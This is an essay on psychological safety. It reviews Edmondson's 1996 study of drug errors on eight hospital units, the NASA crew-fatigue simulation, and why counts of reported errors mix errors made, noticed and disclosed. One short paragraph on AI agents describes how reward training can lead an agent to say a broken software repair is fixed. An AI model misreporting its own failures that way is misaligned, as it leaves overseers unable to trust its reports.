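# Psychological safety and why better teams report more errors

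## How errors are counted, and why good teams were expected to make fewer

Psychological safety is a shared belief in a team that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake. Research on it grew out of a result that puzzled Amy Edmondson in the early 1990s, when she was a doctoral student at Harvard. She expected hospital units with better teamwork to make fewer drug errors, but those units had more errors on record. Her explanation was that their staff hid fewer of their errors.

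The result looks odd only if you know how hospitals learn about errors and why researchers had decent reasons to expect strong teams to make fewer.

### What counts as an error

An error is an avoidable departure from what a person intended or a task required, whether or not it does harm. A nurse who gives a tablet two hours late has made an error even if the patient is unharmed. An adverse drug event is an injury that a drug causes, and researchers call it preventable when an error caused it. Most errors injure nobody, and some adverse drug events involve no error, as when a patient with no known allergies reacts badly to a correctly prescribed antibiotic.

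A near miss is an error or hazard that could have harmed someone but did not. *Medication Administration Safety* (2008), a chapter in a US government handbook for nurses, uses the term both when somebody intercepts the wrong drug before it reaches the patient and when the patient takes the drug but is not harmed. The difference matters when judging a team, because the first requires an alert colleague and the second is luck.

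The chapter also cites an estimate by Bates, a physician who studies drug safety, that for every medication error that harms a patient, there are 100 that do not, most of them undetected. If this estimate is right, a study that counts only injuries captures about one error in a hundred.

### How hospitals find out

No hospital has a list of all its errors. It can only measure a detected error rate, which is the number of errors that staff or investigators learn of per order, per patient or per day. They learn of errors in three main ways, and each misses different kinds.

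Voluntary reporting is the cheapest way to count errors. A staff member fills in an incident report, a form that describes an error, a near miss or an injury, and sends it to the hospital's managers or safety staff. Many errors go uncounted because nobody notices them, or because those who do are unwilling to report them. Staff seldom report near misses, partly because a clinician who caught the mistake in time may feel there is nothing to report. Nurses file more reports than physicians do, and nurses' mistakes in giving drugs appear in them more often than doctors' mistakes in prescribing or pharmacists' mistakes in dispensing. A manager who took the reports at face value would therefore conclude that nurses make most of the errors.

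Chart review depends less on staff being honest. Reviewers read patients' records and look for signs of error or harm, such as an abrupt change of dose or an order for an antidote. In the famous Harvard Medical Practice Study, Lucian Leape and colleagues examined more than 30,000 discharges from 51 hospitals in New York State in 1984. *Medication Administration Safety* recounts that they found an adverse event in 3.7 percent of the hospitalizations. They judged 58 percent of those events preventable. But an event counted only if it lengthened the stay or left the patient with a new disability at discharge, so the figure excludes any wrong dose that a pharmacist stopped. Charts also contain only what staff write in them, so if a nurse gives the wrong tablet but records the right one, the chart shows no error.

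In direct observation, a trained observer follows staff at work, watches them give each dose and compares it with the order. This catches errors that nobody on the unit noticed, and it generally gives the most accurate count. But it is expensive, so it covers only a few shifts on a few units, and people may take more care when someone is watching. It also misses errors in the order itself, because the observer checks only whether the dose matches the order.

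Published figures therefore vary widely. *Medication Administration Safety* lists studies of pediatric intensive care units with 5.7, 14.6 and 26 medication errors per 100 orders. The share of errors that researchers trace to the prescribing stage runs from 3 percent in one study to 79 percent in another. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between hospitals, but a good part of it probably reflects where researchers looked for errors. The chapter concludes that nobody can estimate the actual rates, in part because staff and investigators do not detect every error or report every one they detect.

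In the hospital study that Edmondson joined, a small team of nurses tracked errors for six months by talking with doctors and nurses and by reading patients' charts several times a week. This was much more thorough than waiting for staff to submit forms, but it still relied on what staff were willing to tell the team.

### One drug, ten points

Drug errors suit a study of teams because many people are involved in giving each dose. Bates and Leape identified ten points between prescription and patient where an error can occur or someone can catch one. Suppose, for example, that a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient who is allergic to it.

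1. The doctor writes the prescription, and has now made the error.
2. The order goes to the unit's secretary.
3. The secretary transcribes it.
4. A nurse picks up the transcribed order.
5. The nurse verifies it and transcribes it again.
6. The nurse hands it off to the pharmacist.
7. The pharmacist dispenses the drug.
8. The pharmacy sends it back to a nurse on the unit.
9. The nurse administers it.
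10. The patient receives it.

Only the doctor has made a mistake here, and the nurse who verifies the order, the pharmacist, the nurse at the bedside and the patient all have a chance to stop the drug. But each time the order is handed over or copied, there is also another chance for error. If each of the ten steps went right 99 times in 100, independently of the others (an invented figure, for illustration), something would still go wrong with nearly one order in ten.

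Patients are protected from an ordering error when someone who handles the order later questions it. In one study that *Medication Administration Safety* cites, Leape and colleagues found that pharmacists intercepted 70 percent of physicians' ordering errors. Each interception means that a pharmacist doubted a doctor's order and acted on that doubt. The same chapter notes that nurses and pharmacists who query a prescription can meet with aggressive behavior, which may discourage them from asking the next time.

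One could argue, before collecting any data, that a unit whose members talk easily and check one another's work should harm fewer patients than one whose members avoid speaking up. But this reasoning can't establish how large the effect is, or whether it occurs on real wards. The researchers looked to aviation for evidence.

### Tired crews that flew better

The expectation that good teams would make fewer errors came from a study of fatigue. In the 1980s, H. Clayton Foushee and colleagues at NASA wanted to know how dangerous fatigue is in short-haul flying. Laboratory studies had already linked it to worse performance, but on tasks that were little like flying an airliner. The researchers therefore put 20 volunteer crews from twin-engine jets through a full simulated trip, which they described in their 1986 report, *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*.

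Ten of the crews flew the simulator within two to three hours of finishing a three-day tour of duty. Edmondson's *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*, a Behavioral Scientist extract from her 2023 book, describes shifts of eight to ten hours on those tours, with at least five and sometimes as many as eight takeoffs and landings. The other ten crews were rested, having had at least three days off according to NASA, or at least two according to Edmondson.

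In the simulated trip, bad weather forced the pilots to abandon their first approach, and then a hydraulic system failed, according to a description from Michael Schrage's book *Serious Play* that the blog Isegoria quotes. The two pilots had to choose another place to land and to extend the landing gear and flaps by hand while flying the approach faster than normal. This is hard to do alone, and the simulation was presumably designed to create that workload.

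The crews coming off duty were, as expected, significantly more fatigued than the rested crews. But they made fewer serious operational errors, and an expert observer rated their performance significantly higher on several dimensions that matter for safety. They also communicated significantly more, which the NASA researchers took, in line with earlier research, as a sign that communication predicts how well a crew performs.

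Edmondson adds that the fatigued pilots made more errors individually than the rested ones, even though they made fewer as crews. Both can be true if one pilot can undo the other's mistake before it matters. Suppose a tired pair makes ten slips and catches eight, while a rested pair makes six and catches three (these numbers are also invented). Two slips get through in the tired cockpit and three in the rested one. The individual count comes only from Edmondson's retelling, but the NASA summary supports the rest of the story.

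The researchers thought the tired pilots caught more errors because most of their crews had just spent three days flying together, whereas the rested pilots had usually not flown together recently. When they reanalyzed the data, whether a crew had recently flown together mattered far more than fatigue did.

This reading is persuasive, but the experiment was not designed to test it. Three days of duty made the pilots tired, but also familiar with each other, and gave them a lot of recent flying practice, which might help a pilot whoever sits in the next seat. The reanalysis could separate these effects only to the extent that some crews broke the pattern, and there cannot have been many of those among 20 crews. The simulator results show fairly clearly that something about three days of shared work outweighed the effects of fatigue.

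Accident records also suggest that crews new to each other have more accidents. American accident investigators later reviewed 37 airline accidents involving crew error. For 16 of them, they could establish whether the captain and first officer were on their first flight together, and in 7 of those 16 they were. At four airlines that supplied scheduling data, newly formed crews flew an estimated share of about 3 to 10.5 percent of all flights, so new pairings were far more common in the accidents than chance would suggest. The numbers are small, and the comparison is complicated a little by captains' tendency to take the controls themselves on a first flight with a new partner, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

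*Crew Familiarity*, a study of 154 flights in normal airline service, also found more errors among crews who had not flown together recently, but those crews managed their errors no worse than familiar crews did. That doesn't fit well with the idea that familiar pilots are better at catching and correcting each other's errors. Perhaps they just make fewer errors because each knows what the other is about to do. These are different mechanisms, and popular accounts of the NASA study include only one of them, but both predict fewer errors from crews used to working together, which was all the hospital researchers needed.

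J. Richard Hackman, a Harvard psychologist who studied what makes cockpit crews effective, concluded that crews should stay together. Harvard Magazine reported his view that everyone agreed these "hard crews" were valuable, but airlines and pilot unions preferred to keep mixing them. Leape, who was by then planning to measure medication errors in hospitals, noticed Hackman's work and thought a ward was like a cockpit. He called Hackman to ask for help. Hackman didn't have time and suggested his doctoral student, Edmondson.

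She hypothesized that, as in aviation, units with better teamwork would have lower error rates. By her own account in Behavioral Scientist, she was hoping for a simple, unsurprising result that would satisfy a program requirement. In the simulator, an expert watched each crew, so its rating did not depend on whether the pilots admitted errors, but on the wards, part of the count came from what nurses and doctors told the investigators. This difference got little attention at the time.

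### The same question for AI systems

A similar dependence on self-report arises with artificial intelligence. An agent is an AI system that takes several steps with tools, such as a web browser or code editor, to complete a task. It is usually built on a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. A grader is the person, program or model that scores the agent's output. In training by reward, the model attempts many tasks, the grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of behavior more likely. A failure report is the agent's own statement that it did not complete a task, broke an instruction or is unsure of its result. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair software and the repair does not work. Whether the agent reports the failure or says that everything is fixed can depend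 on which kind of message the grader scored higher in training.

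## The study of eight hospital units

Edmondson (1996) opens *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, her paper about the hospital units, with a drug error. A heart surgery patient should have been receiving heparin, which prevents blood clots, but a bag of lidocaine, an anesthetic that also treats irregular heartbeats, was hanging in its place. An evening nurse discovered this more than 24 hours after the patient's admission, when at least six professionals had already been responsible for the patient. Edmondson argues that failing to notice an error matters as much as making it. She wanted to know whether some groups of staff are better than others at catching errors before they do harm.

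### How the investigators counted errors

*Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) describes the larger project that Edmondson had joined. From February to July 1993, the researchers looked for drug errors in 11 units of two Boston teaching hospitals, Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General. Edmondson studied eight randomly selected units.

Trained nurses visited each unit at least once a day to ask staff about possible errors and injuries and to check every patient's record for signs of them. Edmondson wrote in 2023 that they read the charts several times a week, but both papers from the 1990s describe daily review. Staff could also send in confidential written reports. When the investigators suspected an error, someone from the same profession interviewed each person who knew about it. The interviewers promised to keep the answers confidential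 and out of any disciplinary proceedings. Two physicians then classified each incident independently.

Edmondson counted preventable adverse drug events and near misses, which the investigators called potential adverse drug events. She didn't count slips that could never have hurt anyone. She then divided the total by patient days, where one patient staying for one day counts as one.

The rates of detected incidents ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. On a unit with 20 patients, the lowest rate equals about one detected incident every three weeks, and the highest about one every two days.

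The investigators made a serious effort to find errors, and the promise of confidentiality removed one obvious reason for hiding them. But they still needed help from staff, especially with mistakes at the bedside. Leape and Bates's team found that colleagues intercepted nearly half of physicians' ordering errors but only 2 percent of nurses' errors in giving drugs. Errors in giving drugs made up 38 percent of the total. If nobody else catches a wrong dose, the nurse who gave it may be the only person who could report it.

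To measure teamwork, Edmondson adapted a questionnaire that Hackman had developed for cockpit crews. Of the 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists who received it, 159 (55 percent) returned it, about 20 per unit. They rated how well the nurse manager coached the staff and set direction, how well people on the unit got along, and how well the unit performed. According to Behavioral Scientist, she distributed the survey in the first of the six months. This makes it slightly less likely that the errors influenced the ratings, because most of the errors counted hadn't happened yet.

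### Higher ratings, higher error rates

Edmondson averaged the ratings within each unit and compared the eight averages with the eight error rates. She used Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the units. You rank them from 1 to 8 on coaching, rank them again on errors, and take the difference *d* between each unit's two ranks. With eight units and no ties, the correlation is

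ρ = 1 − (sum of all the *d*²) / 84

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If the orders match except that one unit is four places out, which shifts four others by one place each, the squared differences in rank add up to 16 + 4 = 20 and the correlation is .76.

Units that their members rated more highly tended to have more detected errors, the opposite of what Edmondson had expected. Detected errors correlated .76 with perceived unit performance and .74 with each of the other three measures: coaching, direction setting and the quality of relationships.

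The paper gives p < .03 for each of these results, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a correlation less than three times in a hundred. That figure is probably one-sided, counting only chance results in the same direction. If you count both directions, which seems fairer when the result contradicts the prediction, a correlation across eight units has to reach about .74 to pass the conventional 5 percent test, and these results barely do. The four correlations are also not independent, because they all use the same eight error rates, and someone who admires the nurse manager will probably rate the unit's relationships and performance highly too.

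The association between teamwork and errors became slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for severity of illness. The adjustment matters because, even if the pattern is real, the best managers might run the units with the sickest patients. Sicker patients get more drugs, and every dose is a chance for error. The larger project covered five intensive care units and six general ones, so its units must have differed a lot in how ill their patients were.

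Nonpreventable adverse drug events, the injuries that involve no error, provide another check. If the highly rated units had simply given more drugs to frailer patients, or if the investigators had looked harder there, those units should also have had more of these injuries. Willingness to report should make little difference to the count, because staff have little reason to conceal an injury that was nobody's fault. Edmondson found no relationship between nonpreventable events and the unit measures she tested. That fits her explanation, although a study of eight units could easily miss a moderate relationship.

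### Errors that came to light only through staff

The most useful figures in the paper are in a note, where Edmondson splits the errors by how the investigators learned of them.

Suppose an open unit and a fearful unit each make 20 serious errors, and the charts reveal five in each. Staff on the open unit tell the investigators about ten of the remaining 15, while staff on the fearful unit mention two. The open unit then has 15 detected errors and the fearful one has seven, and the whole gap comes from what staff volunteered. If the open unit actually made twice as many errors as the fearful one, its charts should reveal about twice as many too.

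Edmondson's explanation therefore predicts that good leadership will correlate much more strongly with errors known only from voluntary reports than with errors that also appear in charts. Her results roughly fit this prediction. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated .79 with coaching and .76 with direction setting, both significant. For errors that chart review also found, the correlations were .31 and .41, and neither was significant. She took this as evidence that units differ in their willingness to report errors.

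The split is the most direct evidence on whether good units make more errors or just report more of them. The main correlations fit both explanations equally well, but the split favors more reporting, at least over the simplest version of the claim that good units make more errors.

The split leaves some room for doubt, because staff also write the charts. A nurse who is afraid to mention a mistake may be just as careful about what she writes in them, which could explain why the chart correlations are still positive. The two routes probably also pick up different errors. A bad order stays in the record, but a slip at the bedside may leave no trace unless someone mentions it. Well-led units could have had more bedside slips and about the same number of bad orders. I would not expect this, and nothing in the study suggests it, but the split cannot rule it out.

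Teams that talk about their work may also notice errors that silent teams miss, and staff can report only the errors they notice. The highly rated units had more intercepted errors as well as more detected ones, which suggests that staff there were questioning one another's work and not only admitting their own mistakes.

### How much eight units can show

The gap between .79 and .31 looks large. To see how much weight it can bear, one can put an approximate 95 percent interval around each correlation using a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher. First convert the correlation *r* to a new scale, where *n* is the number of units:

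z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a margin of 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For a correlation of .79, *z* is 1.07. With eight units, the margin is 1.96 / √5, or 0.88. Adding and subtracting this margin, then converting back, gives a 95% interval from .19 to .96. The method is only approximate for rank correlations in so small a sample, but it is good enough to show that the estimate is imprecise.

| Comparison in Edmondson's study | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
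|---|---|---|
| Detected errors and perceived unit performance | .76 | .12 to .95 |
| Detected errors and nurse manager coaching | .74 | .07 to .95 |
| Detected errors and willingness-to-report score | .55 | −.25 to .90 |
| Detected errors and mistakes not being held against you | .44 | −.38 to .87 |
| Coaching and errors known only from voluntary reports | .79 | .19 to .96 |
| Coaching and errors also found by chart review | .31 | −.50 to .83 |

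The last two intervals overlap across most of their length. That doesn't prove the two correlations are equal, but a rough test also gives little evidence that they differ. If they came from separate sets of units, chance would produce a gap this wide nearly one time in four. They come from the same units, which makes the proper calculation more complicated, but eight units are too few to provide strong evidence under any calculation.

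With only eight units, a single unit can change the correlation a great deal. If two rankings of the units are identical, moving the top unit in one of them to the bottom lowers the correlation from 1 to .33, about the size of the chart figure.

The survey questions closest to the explanation gave weaker results than the general ratings of leadership and performance. If willingness to report connects good leadership to high error counts, a survey score for willingness to report should correlate well with those counts. The correlation was .55, and it was .44 for a single item about whether a mistake on this unit is held against you, which Edmondson reverse-scored so that a higher number meant less blame. Neither correlation was significant. Both measures did differ significantly between units, so the units do seem to have had different climates, meaning different shared perceptions of what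 the unit punishes, but the study couldn't firmly tie those differences to the error rates.

In the 2023 account, Edmondson presents the item about mistakes as one of two pieces of evidence that supported her new idea. She writes that it correlated with the detected error rates and that she didn't think this was a coincidence. But if there were no real relationship, a sample of eight units would still produce a correlation of .44 or stronger, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time. She may well be right that the item predicted speaking up in later research, but in this study the result was weak, though in the expected direction.

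### An observer who had not seen the numbers

The other piece of evidence came from a second researcher. When Edmondson first took her explanation to Leape, he was understandably extremely skeptical. His project was mainly meant to estimate how often drug errors happen, and she was suggesting that some units had been hiding theirs. She needed evidence that didn't come from the survey or the error counts, and she didn't trust herself to collect it because she now wanted the units to differ.

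With Hackman's support, she hired a research assistant, Andy Molinsky, who didn't know the error rates, the survey results or the new hypothesis. He spent several days on each unit, watching people work and interviewing them during their breaks, and then ranked the eight units by how openly people discussed mistakes.

He found very different places to work. On the most open unit, the nurse manager told him that a certain level of error was bound to occur and that a "nonpunitive environment" was essential. On the most authoritarian one, a nurse who had hurt a patient described being made to feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that managers of the open units often wore scrubs, like their staff, while those of the punitive units tended to wear business suits. Robert Sutton, a Stanford professor who studies organizations, collected more of the nurses' remarks in CIO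 Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003). One nurse on the two units with the most recorded errors called mistakes natural and normal to document, while nurses on the two with the fewest warned that "heads will roll" and complained of a manager who treated them like two-year-olds.

These interviews are persuasive in a way the correlations are not, because people described their own motives for concealing errors. But the interviews can't be used to count the errors that went unreported.

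In her 1996 paper, Edmondson called the match between Molinsky's ranking and the error rates "strikingly consistent", with one unit "noticeably out of place". In the 2023 account, the ranking is "nearly perfectly correlated" with the error rates, and the misplaced unit is no longer mentioned. How much this matters depends on how far out of place the unit was. If the other seven units were in matching order, moving one unit two places would leave a correlation of .93, but moving it four places would lower it to .76, which is good but far from perfect. The 2023 account also describes Molinsky as "double-blind". "Blind" would be enough, since double-blinding normally means that the people under study don't know which treatment they are getting, and nobody here was getting one.

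Not knowing the error rates protected the observer's ranking from wishful thinking, as intended, but it doesn't settle whether openness leads to more reported errors or more errors make a unit seem open. A unit with many errors has more of them to talk about, and an observer who spends a few days there may conclude that its staff are open. The remarks about blame and punishment make this less likely to be the full explanation, because they concern how managers react to a mistake, however many mistakes there are. Still, the ranking and the error rates are less independent than they first appear.

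One of the tables in Edmondson's paper contained an error. A reader pointed it out, and she acknowledged it when she later printed a corrected version.

### What Edmondson claimed in 1996

In her 1996 paper, Edmondson writes that detected error rates depend on at least two things: how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. She suggests that willingness may be the larger influence where errors have serious consequences. She claims that it varies systematically with how open staff believe their unit's leaders are, and she proposes that a manager's behavior can start a climate of openness or fear that reinforces itself.

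She writes that actual errors are "confounded inextricably with detected errors" and that researchers cannot feasibly separate the two in most real workplaces. She therefore does not claim to have shown that the better-led units made fewer errors, or even the same number. Open, well-coordinated units might make fewer mistakes, but she calls this speculation that her data cannot directly support.

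The study cannot show which units actually made more errors, because it counted only the errors that were detected. Suppose the unit with 23.7 detected incidents per thousand patient days really had 30. If the unit with 2.3 really had 10, the first unit would be disclosing far more of its errors and still making three times as many. If the second unit really had 40, it would be both more secretive and more dangerous. Edmondson's central claim about willingness to report errors holds in both cases, but a patient would have reason to choose the second unit in one case and the first in the other.

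Because of the same uncertainty, she worries that the teams that most need to improve may be the least likely to bring up the errors they could learn from, so their managers may think all is well.

The term "psychological safety" does not appear in the paper. Edmondson writes about how safe people think it is to discuss mistakes on their unit, which is an early form of the same idea, but the name and the survey scale came later. The study did not measure psychological safety as researchers now define it. Its closest measures were the willingness score and the item about mistakes, and those gave the weak results.

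### How the story grew

Most people learn of this study through retellings, which are usually neater than the paper. *Secret Errors Kill*, a magazine article that describes the open units as psychologically safe, reports "almost a direct linear relationship" between openness and detected error rates. It correctly specifies "detected" errors, but a rank correlation can't show that a relationship is linear because it uses only the order of the units. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) coverage of Edmondson's talk at its 2019 meeting, the better teams "reported" higher error rates and further investigation "proved her right".

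Changing "detected" to "reported" builds the conclusion into the description, because a count of the errors people chose to report would naturally reflect their willingness to report. The actual rate came from investigators who also read every chart every day, so it was surprising that openness mattered so much. Sutton's version in CIO Insight goes furthest in this direction. He attributes the error figures to questionnaires that the nurses filled in, and leaves out the investigators and the charts.

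Other mistakes in accounts of the study matter less. In *Creating Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Nickisch wrongly dates the study to the late 1990s and places all the teams in the same hospital. One research library's catalogue entry for Edmondson's paper reverses the finding, stating that coordinated teams made fewer errors, which is what Edmondson had expected to find.

Most accounts of the study leave out a complication that the journalist Charles Duhigg includes. As quoted in the newsletter Rise With Drew, he says that some strong teams encouraged nurses to admit mistakes while other strong teams made them hesitate, so the difference wasn't simply between strong and weak teams. This is consistent with a correlation of about .75, which allows for a unit or two that doesn't fit the pattern. "Better teams report more errors" is also too simple a summary, because a team can be good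 in other respects and still be a bad place to admit a mistake.

Edmondson has told the story both cautiously and with more certainty. In her 2023 account, she concludes that better teams "probably" don't make more mistakes, which keeps some of the original caution, but she also states as fact that many errors stayed hidden when people felt unable to reveal them. On the podcast Coaching for Leaders (2024), she said that she hadn't been able to prove her explanation in the hospital study, and that many later studies had shown "fairly conclusively" that psychological safety predicts how well teams learn and perform. Those later findings are about learning and performance, so they don't show how many drug errors went unreported in the eight hospital units in 1993.

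## What a count of reported errors measures

Edmondson could not tell which of her units made the most errors. Anyone who counts reports faces the same difficulty, whether the reports come from nurses, pilots or AI agents. A report appears only if somebody makes an error, somebody notices it, and a person who noticed it decides to disclose it. The number of reports is therefore a product:

reports = errors made × share noticed × share of noticed errors disclosed

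The last share is the staff's willingness to report. The equation is exact if nobody reports the same error twice or reports something that wasn't an error.

### Three invented units

Suppose unit A makes 100 errors in a year. Its staff notice 60 percent of them and report half of those, so the hospital receives 30 reports. Unit B makes 200 errors, but its staff notice only 40 percent and report a tenth of those, so the hospital receives 8. A manager who treated the number of reports as the number of errors would conclude that unit B was safer, although it makes twice as many errors.

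When people say that better teams report more errors, they usually have a pair like A and B in mind. A third unit, C, makes 200 errors, as B does, but its staff are as likely as A's to notice and disclose each one. C files 60 reports, twice as many as A, only because it makes twice as many errors. Someone who had learned from A and B that a high count is a good sign would wrongly conclude that C is better than A.

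| Unit | Errors made | Noticed | Reported | Noticed but kept quiet | Never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 200 | 80 | 8 | 72 | 120 |
| C | 200 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

When you compare two units, the ratios for errors made, share noticed and share disclosed multiply too. If Unit A makes half as many errors as Unit B, notices 1.5 times the share and discloses five times the share of those it notices, it files 0.5 × 1.5 × 5 = 3.75 times as many reports. The hospital sees only the 3.75, which many other combinations could also produce.

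### The same arithmetic on real wards

Researchers can measure what share of errors staff notice and report if they look for the errors themselves. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, reviewed 3,291 patient records at two teaching hospitals in Sydney and found 539 prescribing errors likely to hurt someone. According to the records, staff had noticed 118 of these errors, or 22 percent. They reported seven, or 6 percent of those they had noticed.

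If staff had disclosed every error they noticed, the hospitals would have received 118 reports, about 17 times as many as they did. If staff had noticed every error but still disclosed only 6 percent, the hospitals would have received 32. Greater willingness to report could therefore have raised the count much more than better noticing. But staff could not have reported the other 421 errors if nobody had noticed them. Macquarie University's *Medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*, the press release for the study, adds that staff may have caught some of these without writing anything down. In that case, they noticed more than 22 percent of the errors and disclosed less than 6 percent of those they noticed.

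*Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024) found similar proportions at two Australian children's hospitals. Staff there noticed 580 of 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors and reported 25. Observers also saw 2,883 clinical errors in giving drugs at these hospitals, and 2,043 doses given with at least one error in the earlier study. Staff reported none of them. The absence of reports doesn't show whether the nurses were unaware of the errors or didn't want to report them.

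### How different Edmondson's units would have to be

The highest detected error rate in Edmondson's study was about ten times the lowest. If those two units made errors at the same rate, and investigators learned of errors only from staff, then the share of errors that staff both noticed and disclosed must have differed about tenfold. For example, staff on the unit with the highest detected rate might notice 80 percent of errors and disclose 60 percent of those, or 48 percent of all errors. Staff on the unit with the lowest rate might notice 25 percent and disclose 19 percent of those, or just under 5 percent of all errors.

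Willingness to report does vary that much between settings. In *Medication incidents in primary care medicine*, a Swiss study in which doctors reported drug errors to researchers, the doctors' answers to a final questionnaire implied that they had reported about two thirds of the errors they noticed, more than ten times the share in Sydney. But the Swiss doctors had volunteered for a study whose purpose was reporting, so the gap between them and busy hospital staff doesn't show that two wards in the same city would differ as much.

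The charts also make it harder to explain a tenfold gap by staff silence alone. Edmondson's colleagues read them every day and found some errors that nobody had volunteered. If the charts revealed the same share of errors on every unit, that share would have to be less than a tenth for silence alone to produce the gap, even if staff on the lowest unit disclosed nothing more and staff on the highest disclosed everything. That seems low for daily review by trained nurses. Chance is also a poor explanation, because on a unit with 20 patients the lowest and highest rates come to about 8 and 86 incidents in six months.

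The two units therefore probably differed in how many errors they made, or in how honestly staff kept the charts. This counts against retellings in which candor explains the whole difference, but it doesn't refute Edmondson, who never claimed that the true rates were equal.

### From many reports to candor

To get from "this unit reports many errors" to "people on this unit are candid", you have to accept four premises:

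1. The units make errors at about the same rate.
2. Their staff notice about the same share of those errors.
3. The same rules determine what staff report and how.
4. Staff who disclose more do so because they feel able to admit mistakes.

Error rates differ between units for reasons that have little to do with teamwork, such as which patients they treat and which drugs they use. In England, organizations called trusts run the hospitals of the National Health Service (NHS). NHS England's *Patient safety reporting* (2015) warns that trusts keep merging, closing, and adding or losing services with very different risks. A change in the number of patients can also change the count. In the first year of the pandemic, according to NHS England (2021), reports fell by 21.5 percent at specialist acute trusts and rose by 7.1 percent at ambulance trusts. The fall at specialist trusts was most likely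 due to less planned work rather than less willingness to report. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences, as Edmondson did for severity of illness, but that adjustment does not account for differences in how careful staff are.

Noticing is easy to overlook because a count of reports does not show how many errors staff noticed. If the staff of a unit make 100 errors, notice 90 and report a third of those, they file 30 reports, the same number as unit A, although they are less willing to report what they notice. Members of good teams may well notice more errors because they check one another's work. If so, better teams still report more errors, but a manager who wants more reports should improve the checking as well as reassure the staff.

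Staff at one of the two children's hospitals noticed more prescribing errors than staff at the other, but Li and colleagues found no difference in how many they reported. If the hospitals did report equally often, the one that noticed more errors reported a smaller share of them. But there were only 25 reports of potentially serious errors between them, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in reporting.

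Staff can also see an event and not report it for reasons that have little to do with fear, such as not thinking of it as something to report. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) asked hospitals whether they had captured harm events that its own reviewers had found in the care of older and disabled patients. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that they had missed half. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, and another 18 percent were of a kind the hospital didn't normally record.

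Reporting rules can change a count even when nothing changes on the wards. Between 2021 and 2024, English trusts moved from the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) to Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report* compares monthly averages under the two systems. Recorded fatal incidents rose from 558 to 1,273 a month, or 128 percent, while harmless ones rose by 3.4 percent. NHS England thinks it unlikely that patients were coming to more harm. One possible explanation is that hospitals used to check severity ratings before uploading reports, whereas the new system receives reports live, some from people who don't yet know the form.

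The old system's counts also jumped oddly. It received reports of 276,300 incidents in May 2022 and 183,903 in June, a fall of a third. Hospitals uploaded their reports by hand, and NHS England's *NRLS data principles* (2016) had already warned of large administrative spikes and of one-off changes when national requirements change. This objection matters a great deal when comparing hospitals, countries or years, but less for Edmondson's study, because the same investigators applied the same definitions to all her units.

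Staff may disclose a larger share of the errors they notice without being more candid. In the Swiss study, reports became less frequent over the months, which the researchers put down to forgetfulness or loss of interest. Official targets can instead increase reporting. NHS Digital's *Patient safety incidents reported* describes a national indicator whose goal was more reporting. A manager can raise such a count by telling everyone to file more forms, and staff may still be just as afraid to admit a serious mistake.

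A report may also have to go through several people. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals reported five of the 15 events that they had captured in their own systems and were required to report to outside authorities. Staff had recorded all 15, so an official who counted only the five that reached the authorities would have blamed the wards for a decision that their managers may have made.

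### Nine reports from a psychiatric hospital

The most direct way to test these premises is to find the errors without waiting for staff to report them. Grasso, Genest and colleagues (2003), in *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors*, did this at the Augusta Mental Health Institute, a 103-bed state psychiatric hospital in Maine. They randomly selected 31 of the 95 patients discharged between June and mid-October 2001. The director of pharmacy and a nurse practitioner read the records of each patient's whole stay, comparing every drug order with its transcription and with the record of doses given.

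They found 2,180 errors. Their method could not catch dispensing mistakes, so the researchers estimated another 14 from errors that pharmacists and nurses had logged over two later months, for a total of 2,194. Staff had reported nine errors through the hospital's usual incident forms.

The reviewers counted some errors that few people would think of reporting. They counted an order for ibuprofen "as needed" if the doctor hadn't specified the need, such as severe pain, and a drug that staff gave but didn't write down. But they rated 58 percent of the errors as carrying a high risk of harm, including an urgent dose of insulin that nobody transcribed or gave. There were about 1,270 of these high-risk errors, or about 140 for every report, even if all nine reports concerned high-risk errors.

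The comparison does not show how many of these errors staff noticed. The nurses were clearly worried about punishment, which suggests that some kept quiet. But the hospital also let technicians without a nursing license copy out the orders and give the drugs, and it was still recovering from heavy staff cuts, so some of the people who made these errors probably never knew they had made them.

Staff at this hospital typically filed a little under 100 error reports a year, which Grasso and colleagues say was more than many hospitals received. Their review implied about 44,000 errors a year, so the reports covered fewer than one error in 400. Anyone who ranked hospitals by their number of reports might still have praised this one for its openness.

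Other comparisons have found far more errors than reports, although the gap varies widely. In two cited by Grasso and colleagues, Bates's team projected a year's errors at Brigham and Women's, one of the hospitals in Edmondson's study, and Classen's team used computerized monitoring to look for injuries from drugs.

| Setting and what researchers counted | Found by researchers | Reported by staff | Ratio |
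|---|---|---|---|
| Maine psychiatric hospital, all medication errors | 2,194 | 9 | 244 to 1 |
| Brigham and Women's, all medication errors in a year | nearly 300,000 (projected) | a few hundred | about 1,000 to 1 |
| Classen's study, adverse drug events only | 731 | 9 | 81 to 1 |
| Two Sydney hospitals, all prescribing errors | 12,567 | about 15 | about 830 to 1 |
| Two Sydney hospitals, those likely to cause harm | 539 | 7 | 77 to 1 |
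| Two children's hospitals, potentially serious prescribing errors | 2,224 | 25 | 89 to 1 |

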